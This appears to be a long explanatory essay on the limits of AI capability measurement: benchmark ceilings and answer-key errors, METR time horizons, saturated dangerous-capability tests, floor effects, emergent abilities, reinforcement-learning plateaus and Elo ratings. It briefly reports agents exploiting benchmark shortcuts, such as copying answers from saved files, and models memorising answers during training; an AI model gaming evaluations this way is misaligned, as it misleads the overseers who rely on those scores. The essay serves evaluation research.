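The highest meaningful score on a benchmark is often below 100% because some of the official answers are wrong. If 4% of them are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 96%. A model that is right 98% of the time scores about 94%, and two-thirds of its recorded mistakes are correct answers. A score well above 96% would be suspicious, because a model can get there only by reproducing the errors, perhaps after seeing the answer key in training.

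Automatic grading of longer tasks can fail in the same way. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, had tests that rejected working solutions.

Small error rates in a test matter most when the test has to establish high reliability. According to METR (2026), measuring the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and the estimated length would be zero for every model, however good it was.

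### Time horizons beyond the longest task

METR developed its main measure, the 50% time horizon, partly because ordinary benchmarks saturate quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it with 170 tasks in research and software engineering. Unlike a score on a fixed set of questions, a time horizon has no upper limit, but measuring longer horizons requires someone to build longer tasks.

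METR first asks skilled professionals to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed, or estimates the time if it has no reliable measurement. An AI model then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. It also averages over quite different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

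The estimate of *h* is most reliable when the suite has many tasks shorter than *h* and many longer ones. For an example near the suite's upper limit, suppose *β* is 1 and the estimate depends mainly on the longest tasks, ten of which take 16 hours each. The formula then reduces to *h* = *t* × *p*/(1 − *p*), so the horizon is 16 hours multiplied by the odds of success.

| Successes on ten 16-hour tasks | Estimated horizon |
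| --- | --- |
| 5 | 16 hours |
| 7 | 37 hours |
| 8 | 64 hours |
| 9 | 144 hours |
| 10 | no upper limit |

If the model had one more success than its current 8, the estimate would rise by 80 hours, while one fewer would lower it by 27. The uncertainty range therefore lies mostly above the estimate, and it extends even higher if *β* is below 1. Only testing the model on longer tasks, including some it fails, could lower the upper limit.

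METR's actual suite had the same weakness. In January, METR (2026) expanded it from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This tightened the upper limits, but no task took more than 30 hours. A few weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at more than 80% of the suite. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. The upper limit of 66 hours, well over a working week, matters more for ruling out a dangerous level of autonomy.

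When a model is near the limit of what the task suite can measure, even its results on easy tasks can distort the estimate. METR's note on its modelling choices reports that if one counts Opus 4.6 as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon falls from 12 hours to 9, although its record is now better. A few odd failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallow, and without them it can drop more steeply. Leaving out the publicly available tasks also lowers the estimate, to about 7 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

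The overall trend is more certain than the individual time horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in those completion times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower individual horizons by a factor of 2.3.

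Even a reliable trend can mislead about the pace of improvement, because equal multiples of the time a task takes people are not equal steps in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the systems hardly increased between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steadily improving model would get through the first range quickly and then appear to slow down.

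METR released a harder set of tests on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have horizons of about a working week, and that these are still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is longer than any task in the earlier suite, so if METR had kept the old tasks, its success rates would have flattened near the top while the models kept improving.

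The new suite also has weaknesses. Most of its human completion times are estimates, as Faisal notes, because timing people on such long tasks is slow and expensive. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. By the time the tasks were ready, models might already be able to do most of them.

### Ruling out danger without a hard enough test

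Developers have often tested models on tasks that are easier than causing the harm they worry about. If a model cannot do the easier task, it presumably cannot do the harder one. When a model passes, the developer loses this reason to think it is safe, but has not shown that it is dangerous.

Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests of AI research ability that Anthropic had used to conclude that earlier models were below AI Safety Level 4, a tier of its safety policy that requires stronger protections. Anthropic then asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and they said no.

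The survey's one advantage over the tests was that its questions were directly about the work the threshold describes. But it was a small poll of people employed by the company that wanted to release the model. Outsiders cannot rerun it, and a yes-or-no answer gives little warning that a model is getting close to the threshold.

Anthropic has since changed what it measures. Its July 2026 safety policy sets a threshold for the pace of progress, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The company would meet the threshold if capabilities were advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI was a plausible cause of the speedup. In November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

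METR investigated the same question from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the result as showing that progress was roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, but the interval includes rates well below and well above double.

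Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Measuring the pace of progress also still requires hard tests. One figure Mowshowitz cites comes from the ECI, an index Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Such an index can register further gains only if the newest models still fail some of its tasks.

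Another replacement is to have people judge open-ended work. METR's November update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models still have plenty of room to improve on this test. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on it, whereas every model had been clearly below the bar a year earlier. But the suite has few such tasks, so it would be hard to tell a plateau from a slow rise.

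AI companies have also started to report how models perform on their own employees' work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) draws on an OpenAI post and the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Naam finds that the length of tasks models can complete 80% of the time is 33 times longer when extrapolated from METR's chart than in OpenAI's internal figure, and 41 times longer than in Google's. The ratios are rough because they compare extrapolations with measurements that differ between the two companies. Still, they suggest that a model can reach the top score on a suite of tidy, automatically graded tasks while failing much shorter everyday work tasks.

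### What a saturated test can still show

A saturated test can still be informative. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a test is valid and covers a clearly defined skill, scores near its ceiling mean that models have mastered the skill. If the invented model completed 97 of the 100 break-ins, the developer should conclude that it can break into networks like these, and should not be reassured by the plateau that followed.

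We may learn whether a test is valid only after models do well on it. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) re-examined CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark of 45 tasks in which an AI agent gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. Top agents had come close to the maximum score. The researchers read records of what the agents did and found 15 errors in the tasks, including wrong answers and unsolvable problems, as well as 20 tasks with shortcuts. In some of these 20, an agent could copy the answer from a saved file without running the code. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to run into these faults.

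Nadgir and colleagues repaired or removed the faulty tasks and added new ones, for a total of 39. The benchmark was still saturated, with one agent solving every task and several others solving all but one. Scores were also high on 19 further tasks, mostly from fields that the original had not covered. The shortcuts were therefore not the main reason for the high scores. But the task set is small, and even a perfect score on 39 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of 91%.

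The result also depended on the scaffold. With the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks in one scaffold and 51% in another. A developer who had tried only the second scaffold would have concluded that the model was far from the maximum score. A model could also get the same score in two scaffolds by solving different tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

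Agents with equal accuracy still differed in other respects. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 97%, the same as GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting, but cost about 60% less. If the task were a cyberattack, that saving would let an attacker try more than twice as many targets on the same budget, even though the success rate would be the same. In repeated runs of five agents, the average success rate was 93%, but the agents' average stated confidence was only 32%, and it distinguished successes from failures no better than chance.

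Finally, to measure how much an agent helped people, five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, in 25 sessions with the agent and 25 without. The unassisted sessions took 2.11 times as long, which probably understates the difference, because five of the unassisted sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent did essentially all the work itself. The trial was small and the researchers were its only participants, but it measured how much faster a person can do the job with the model, which could keep changing after accuracy had stopped.

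## Scores that stay near zero

A test can also fail to measure differences at the bottom of its scale. Scores on many tests for dangerous capabilities stay at or near zero for long periods, as they did on AISI's simulated network attack until a later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed it. The invented run may include tasks with scores that stay at zero. If its 12% comes entirely from 12 easy tasks, the model fails the other 88 every week.

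A score might stay near zero for either of two reasons. One is a floor effect, in which the model is getting better at the task but the test is too hard or too strictly scored to show it. Better measurement would reveal the improvement. The other is that the model lacks the ability. In that case even a more sensitive test would detect nothing, and the developer needs to know whether further training could produce the ability.

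### All-or-nothing scoring

Suppose an attack takes 50 steps and the model gets credit only if every step succeeds. If each step independently succeeds with probability *p*, the whole attack succeeds with probability *p*^50.

| Reliability per step | Whole attacks completed | Average steps completed before the first failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.001% | 4 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 9 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 18 |
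| 98% | 36% | 31 |
| 99% | 61% | 39 |

When a model's success rate on each step rises from 80% to 90%, its error rate halves and it gets more than twice as far on average before failing. Yet the expected number of completed attacks in 100 attempts rises only from almost zero to one half. When the success rate on each step rises from 90% to 99%, the share of attacks completed rises from 0.5% to 61%. The model may have improved steadily throughout.

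The steps of a real task affect one another. A model may notice and repair a mistake, or it may misunderstand the network and fail at every later step. The exact percentages therefore mean little, but the curve will usually still have a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise.

Strict scoring is still often the right choice. A burglar who has to open 50 locks steals nothing if he opens only 49. Windows on Theory argues that many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require a whole series of steps to go right, and that we may not know how to split such a task into simpler parts until something has solved it. Developers need the strict score to know the present danger, but they also need a finer score if they want advance warning.

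### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) brought sudden rises in scores to wide attention. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In one of the paper's many examples, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters.

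Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is another case where a flat line was easy to misread. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance through scale, with 540 billion parameters and no major change of architecture.

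In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from the scoring. Their explanation is the 50-step example with tokens in place of steps. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, the probability that it gets an answer of *L* tokens entirely right is roughly *p*^*L*. As *p* rises, this probability stays near zero and then rises sharply, while the expected number of wrong tokens, roughly *L*(1 − *p*), falls steadily.

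"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" scored GPT-3 models' answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems in two ways. Under exact match, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. When scored by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. With many more test questions, every model was above chance even on exact match, so the published zeros had come partly from tests too small to register a low success rate. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two scores, either exact match or a multiple-choice score that gave credit only if the model rated the right option most likely.

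Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six tasks, they found that the model's loss on the correct answer fell while its accuracy was still near chance. But they thought strict scoring of long answers explained the jumps only partly at best, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues replied with results from Google's LaMDA models, whose jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under a score based on the probability of the right answer.

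That remedy does not always work. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, scored two other multiple-choice benchmarks by probability and still saw sudden rises. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites a similar result from Du and colleagues, who found that abilities appeared once pretraining loss fell to a certain level, and that this threshold remained when they used continuous scores.

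More recent work has not produced a general rule. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. The other 28 should not be read as a count of sudden abilities, because they include tasks on which scores fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. A flat line can also come from comparing models that are too similar. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one collection of models but showed one in another that covered a wider range of losses. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, conclude from the literature that well-chosen scores remove only some of the irregularity.

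Random variation between training runs explains some of the jumps that remain under finer scoring. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of random starts to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs formed a successful cluster and a failing one. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size, but a graph with one run per size could show a smooth climb or a sudden jump, depending on the random starts. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous score, the model's loss on its worst token.

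They found the same split in a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset its final layers to random values 80 times and retrained each copy on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies learned to answer in the required format and others scored near zero. A model three times as large learned the format consistently. A near-zero score from one training run may therefore be bad luck, and a second run with the same setup might succeed.

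*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a model during such a jump. The study used language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each size. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence. The probability it gave the right token stayed very small, then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, though at different times, while some smaller ones never did.

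The leap coincided with the formation of attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. When the researchers copied these patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, the earlier model recovered most of the later one's performance. Even a continuous score would have given little warning in this case. But the main measurements each used a single prompt, and an average over many prompts could rise more gradually.

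### What zero successes can rule out

Schaeffer and colleagues' extra test questions point to a simpler problem, that people read too much into scores of zero. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, called pass@*k*, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With a true success rate of 0.1%, the probability that all 128 attempts fail is 0.999^128, or 88%.

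| Failed attempts in a row | Chance of this if the true rate is 0.1% | Highest true rate still plausible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 99% | 26% |
| 128 | 88% | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 36% | 0.29% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.10% |

The last column gives the success rate at which a run of failures this long would happen 5% of the time. For more than a few dozen attempts, this rate is close to three divided by the number of attempts.

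Snell and colleagues report that the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult coding benchmark. On a test of 100 such problems, the model would have scored zero about 85% of the time.

Whether a success rate of 0.1% is dangerous depends on how often someone can try. An attacker with 5,000 similar targets would expect about five successes. The same model would be of very little use to someone who needs to break into one particular network, where the first failed attempt will alert the defenders.

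The calculation also requires independent attempts. If the model is set to choose the most likely token every time, 128 runs on the same problem may produce the same answer 128 times. Spreading the attempts across different problems puts an upper limit only on the average success rate. A model that fails 3,000 problems after one attempt at each could still have a one-in-ten chance of solving each of 28 of them.

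### An ability that arrived after 450 flat steps

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a language model can gain a missing ability late in reinforcement learning. It introduces DELTA, a collection of programming problems for testing whether this kind of training can teach a model to do something it previously could not.

The main experiment used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers wrote a new text language for describing these factories and designed their own puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions. A program has two kinds of working part. Pullers remove the colour at the front of the tape and direct the robot according to that colour, and painters add a colour at the end. In the HAS family of puzzles, the program must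 accept a robot if its tape contains a particular sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, has 4 billion parameters. There were 742 HAS puzzles for training and 100 for testing. Before training, the model failed all 128 attempts at each test puzzle, 12,800 attempts in total, so its average success rate was probably below about 0.02%.

Sun and colleagues first trained the model with a strict reward of 1 for a program that passed every test case and 0 for anything else. The success rate stayed flat, because a problem provides no signal if every attempt at it fails, as Cai and colleagues pointed out. The formula behind this comes from the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which gives attempt *i* in each group a weight called its advantage:

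*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for that attempt. The update makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and attempts with negative ones less likely. Each group in this experiment had 16 attempts. If one attempt succeeds, the mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the success gets an advantage of +3.9 and each failure gets −0.26. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The denominator is zero too, so implementations either skip the group or add a tiny number to the denominator. Either way, the group contributes nothing to the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model's weights.

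Each training step included 768 attempts across 48 puzzles. At a success rate of one in a million, the model would succeed about once every 1,300 steps. More training under this recipe was almost pointless because each step left the model practically unchanged.

The researchers then tried partial credit, with a reward equal to the share of test cases a program passed. This gave different attempts different rewards, so the model began to learn. But it stopped improving after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of its programs fully correct. Partial credit does not always lead towards a solution. For instance, a program that rejects every robot passes every test where the robot should be rejected.

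Finally, the researchers used partial credit as a warm-up and then switched to the strict reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of the programs were fully correct. The rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%, with no change in the training recipe at that point.

The same strict reward therefore produced a lasting plateau from one starting point and a temporary one from another. After the warm-up, some groups contained a success. At a success rate of 0.5%, a step would include about four successes among its 768 attempts. Each success makes similar programs slightly more likely, which leads to more successes. The early part of this process is almost invisible on a graph whose axis runs to 100%, where even a ninetyfold rise from 0.01% to 0.9% looks flat.

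Training for 1,000 steps took about three days on the researchers' 16 processors, so the 450 flat steps lasted about 32 hours. A developer who tested once a week could have missed both the plateau and the rise.

Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model from another family, in a different set of Manufactoria puzzles, and in a task that required programs to simulate bouncing balls. In the ball task, the model could already solve a few problems, so it needed no warm-up. Its score stayed near zero for about 200 steps and then jumped to around 70%. Its score on problems that combined skills it had practised only separately, such as handling a moving box and gravity, also rose from near zero to 60–70%. One late jump can therefore raise several scores at once, but scores stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different solution.

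A warm-up doesn't always work. On PREPEND, a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, partial credit rose a little and levelled off, while the rate of fully correct programs stayed at zero. The researchers also tried replacing the warm-up for HAS with easier puzzles. Practice on recognising patterns led to near-complete mastery, but practice on similarly hard puzzles that treated the colours as binary digits left the model with a low score.

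*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical account of such plateaus. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers.) In the paper, an idealised model trains on short and long problems together. At first it gets almost no reward on the long problems, except from lucky guesses, which push it in random directions. Training on the short problems keeps sharpening internal features that the long ones also need, even after scores on the short ones have levelled off near the top. Once a longer problem comes within reach, the model's success rate on it rises within a few iterations. A developer watching such a run would see one flat curve near 100% and another near zero while the model was still improving.

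With reinforcement learning, the model went from almost never solving these puzzles to almost always solving them. This is evidence against the view that reinforcement learning only makes a base model's existing solutions more frequent, although the base model may occasionally have found a solution, since its success rate was only shown to be below 0.02%. For monitoring, the size of the improvement matters more than whether the base model's success rate was exactly zero.

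### Problems that earn reward and never improve

In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) found many problems that a model occasionally solved but on which it did not show a late rise like the one in DELTA. They trained three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on mathematics, and studied the problems that each model at first solved less than 10% of the time. They called a problem unlearnable if the model earned some reward on it during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time once performance on separate problems had levelled off.

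| Model | Never earned reward | Learned | Unlearnable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 23.5% | 25.6% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 47.2% | 14.2% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 37.7% | 31.6% | 21.9% |

The researchers trained each model three times. The "unlearnable" and "learned" columns include only problems with the same outcome in all three runs, so the rows don't add up to 100%. Of the hard problems that earned reward and had a consistent outcome, the model failed to learn about 40% to 54%.

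A shortage of successes did not explain this. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues gave each update one correct and seven wrong answers per problem, reusing old correct answers where necessary. The model improved more slowly on the learnable problems and still didn't improve on the unlearnable ones. The gap also remained when they sampled 64 answers per problem, trained on correct solutions from another model, or relaxed the limits on how far each update could change the model. They also had GPT-5 write similar problems and break the originals into subproblems. The model they were training learned the subproblems readily, but this helped little with the originals.

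Chen and colleagues suspect that the model represents these problems badly. They calculated how a correct answer to each one would change the model's weights and found that the changes had little in common with those from other problems, so progress on other problems did not carry over. Many of the correct answers also came from bad reasoning. One model, asked for the volume of a three-dimensional region, treated it as a square, gave it corners with negative coordinates that the question had excluded, and still got the right answer of 32. Rewarding that answer reinforces reasoning that will fail on the next problem.

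Scores on some unlearnable problems did rise sharply when training continued for much longer, but scores on the separate problems fell at the same time. The model had probably memorised answers or found shortcuts. A late jump on training tasks is therefore weak evidence of a new ability unless the score on fresh tasks rises too.

The models were small and worked on mathematics, and the 10% threshold is arbitrary. Lucky successes may also be rarer in the invented break-ins, because stealing a file by accident is much harder than guessing a number. Starting with a better model might end the plateau. Further training on 20 billion tokens before reinforcement learning made the weight changes from hard problems more similar to those from other problems, but that alone does not show that the model would learn to solve the hard ones.

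### Telling a floor effect from a missing ability

In the invented run, the easiest finer score for the 88 failing tasks is the number of steps completed before the first failure. In the ten-step example, where reliability per step rises from 30% to 50% while the score stays at 12%, the average number of completed steps rises from 0.43 to 1.0. Across all 88 tasks, the total rises from about 38 steps to 88, which is large enough to see by comparing two weekly tests.

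This count doesn't measure performance on steps that the model never reaches. The developer can test those by starting the model partway through the attack, for example by giving it a password. If it completes every step separately but never the whole attack, small errors are probably adding up over the sequence. A model that always fails at the same step probably lacks a particular skill, and its score may jump if it learns that skill.

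*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends several further checks before calling a jump real, such as separating easy tasks from hard ones, varying the prompts and removing worked examples from them. The same checks are useful before concluding that a score near zero means the model lacks an ability. If a different prompt raises the score, the model already had the ability and the original test failed to elicit it.

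A finer score is more informative when it rises than when it stays flat. A rise shows some improvement that the strict score did not register, although full success may not follow, as with the PREPEND puzzles. A flat finer score does not rule out the ability appearing later. In Baherwani and colleagues' models, the probability of the right token also stayed tiny until shortly before the models could do the task.

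Running more attempts helps most when the developer records the results separately for each task. In a GRPO run, the model will improve on tasks it always fails only if learning carries over from other tasks or someone changes the training recipe, which may take as little as 100 steps of partial credit. For tasks with a few successes, the success rate needs to be plotted on a logarithmic axis. If the rate is climbing from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, a rapid rise may be close. If successes keep coming but the rate stays flat, this starting model may be unable to learn the task.

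Fine-tuning offers another check, and sometimes a forecast. Snell and colleagues noticed that training a model on examples of a task makes the score leave the floor earlier, in weaker models. More examples move the starting point further. They described the score with the formula

score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

where *L* is the model's pretraining loss, *B* is the score at the floor and *A* sets how steeply the score climbs. *E* is the loss at which the climb begins. Its position depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*:

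*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^*α* + *C*

The researchers fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data, fitted *k*, *α* and *C*, and extrapolated down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. This let them predict the loss at which future models will start to succeed without fine-tuning.

They tested the method on four standard benchmarks, using checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model to predict when 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions would start to improve. All four predictions were accurate. When the researchers withheld the stronger checkpoints, they could still predict the improvement from models trained with about a quarter of the compute at which it occurred on two benchmarks, and about half on the other two. They also predicted that Llama 2 would start to solve APPS problems at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but no model of that size existed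 to test the prediction.

A warning that covers a fourfold increase in compute is useful, but it would have fallen just short of the fivefold gap between Chinchilla, which failed Word in Context, and PaLM, which beat chance. The researchers also chose benchmarks on which they knew larger models succeed, so the experiment cannot measure how often the method would predict an ability that never arrives. They caution that the forecasts may not apply to models with different architectures or training methods, and that fine-tuning may be less effective for agents that must combine many skills, such as the attacker in the invented run.

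For that developer, the fine-tuning result would matter even without a forecast. If a few hundred worked examples raise the model's score above zero on the 88 tasks, anyone who can fine-tune it and has similar examples could do the same. If the score stays at zero, that is reassuring mainly about this model. In Snell and colleagues' experiments, larger models later learned tasks on which the weakest checkpoints had stayed near the floor even after fine-tuning.

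## Ratings earned against a pool of opponents

In a game, as in the invented break-ins, the player is tested against an opponent who may also be improving. Developers of game-playing systems usually report the results as a rating. If the rating levels off, the argument for less frequent testing assumes that the player's skill has levelled off too. That assumption is often wrong, and a rating can also keep rising when the player isn't improving.

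### What an Elo rating measures

The most widely used rating is Elo, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. It turns two players' ratings, *r*₁ and *r*₂, into the score that player 1 should expect per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*r*₂ − *r*₁)/400))

Players with equal ratings should each score 50%. A player who is 100 points ahead should score 64%, rising to 76% at 200 points and 91% at 400. After each game, a player's rating changes by *K* × (*S* − *p*), where *S* is the actual result, *p* is the expected score and *K* is often 16 or 32. If *K* is 16, a player who is 400 points ahead gains about 1.5 points for a win and loses about 14.5 for a defeat.

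*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that only the difference between two ratings affects the prediction. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction the same, so a rating of 2,000 means little unless we know whose results it came from. This is why the invented run's success rate would stay at 12% if attacker and defender improved equally.

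The same thing can happen to a whole pool of players. If everyone has the same *K*, the winner of a game gains exactly as many points as the loser loses, so the average rating of a closed pool never changes. If all its members improve at the same pace, every rating stays flat.

Self-play, in which a system trains by playing against itself, is the extreme case. A system always scores 50% against its current self, from the first day of training to the point where it is far better than any human, so a graph of that score is flat. To measure progress, developers have to compare the newest version with something else, usually earlier versions.

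### Drift

Leela Zero is an open-source Go program whose neural network learned from millions of self-play games. On the full-size board, the project rated each new network only by its results against the previous best one. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2018), co-written by Leela Zero's creator, acknowledges that this caused "some Elo inflation", meaning that the ratings rose faster than the program's strength. Tests against other fixed opponents and much older networks showed that the program was still improving.

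Chance alone can cause this kind of drift. Suppose a project promotes any new network that wins at least 55% of 400 games against the current champion. A candidate exactly as strong as the champion will pass about one time in 40, and it will then be rated at least 35 points higher. After ten such promotions, the latest network will be rated at least 350 points above the original, which implies a score of at least 88% against it, although the true expected score is 50%. The project could find the error by playing the two networks against each other, but not if it only tests candidates against the current champion.

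A new network may also have learned to beat the last champion in particular. Morandin and colleagues saw this when they trained versions of Leela Zero on a 7 × 7 board. For as long as the runs lasted, every training phase produced at least one network that clearly beat the previous best and replaced it, even after the style of play had stopped changing. When they matched networks from different points in a run, they easily found cycles of three or more networks in which each regularly beat the next, sometimes by very large margins.

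They think the problem is mostly specific to the small board, where the networks came close to perfect play. They had set the rules so that White wins if both sides play perfectly. Once a network was almost perfect as White, its play as Black got randomly worse, because training kept pushing it toward tricks that might win a game that is lost against perfect play.

### Cycles

Elo assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C even more often. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this assumption. All three choices get the same rating, so Elo predicts 50% for every match, although the result of each is certain.

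Real players can form cycles too. Balduzzi and colleagues examined two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a rival Go program called Zen. One version of AlphaGo used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other used a policy network, which suggests moves.

| Match | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo (value network) against AlphaGo (policy network) | 70% | 41% |
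| AlphaGo (policy network) against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value network) | 60% | 42% |

Elo ratings give the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. A system that moved around such a cycle during training could keep the same average rating while its results against individual opponents changed greatly.

How much this matters depends on how common cycles are among strong players. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, players signal their identities through their moves, then win or lose on purpose according to a prearranged table. Nobody plays like that, so the proof is weak evidence about ordinary competition.

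Their experiments are more relevant. For most of the games they studied, they generated about 1,000 players from standard search programs, varying how far ahead each one looked and including some that tried to lose. Cycles were most common among middling players and rarer among the best and the worst, so a graph of the results is shaped like a spinning top. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, found a similar shape in more than a billion games between humans. Cycling was greatest at ratings of about 1300 to 1700 and declined among stronger players.

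Both results suggest that Elo should work fairly well near the top. But Czarnecki and colleagues' players mostly came from a few search methods, often on very small boards, and Sanjaya and colleagues' players were people trying to win ordinary games. Neither sample would include a player built to exploit one particular opponent.

### Near-copies in the pool

A player's rating also depends on how many opponents of each kind are in the pool. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors pool has one player who always plays rock, one who always plays paper, and two who always play scissors. If everyone plays everyone else once, rock wins two of its three games and paper wins only one. Rock gets the highest rating and paper the lowest, although paper always beats rock.

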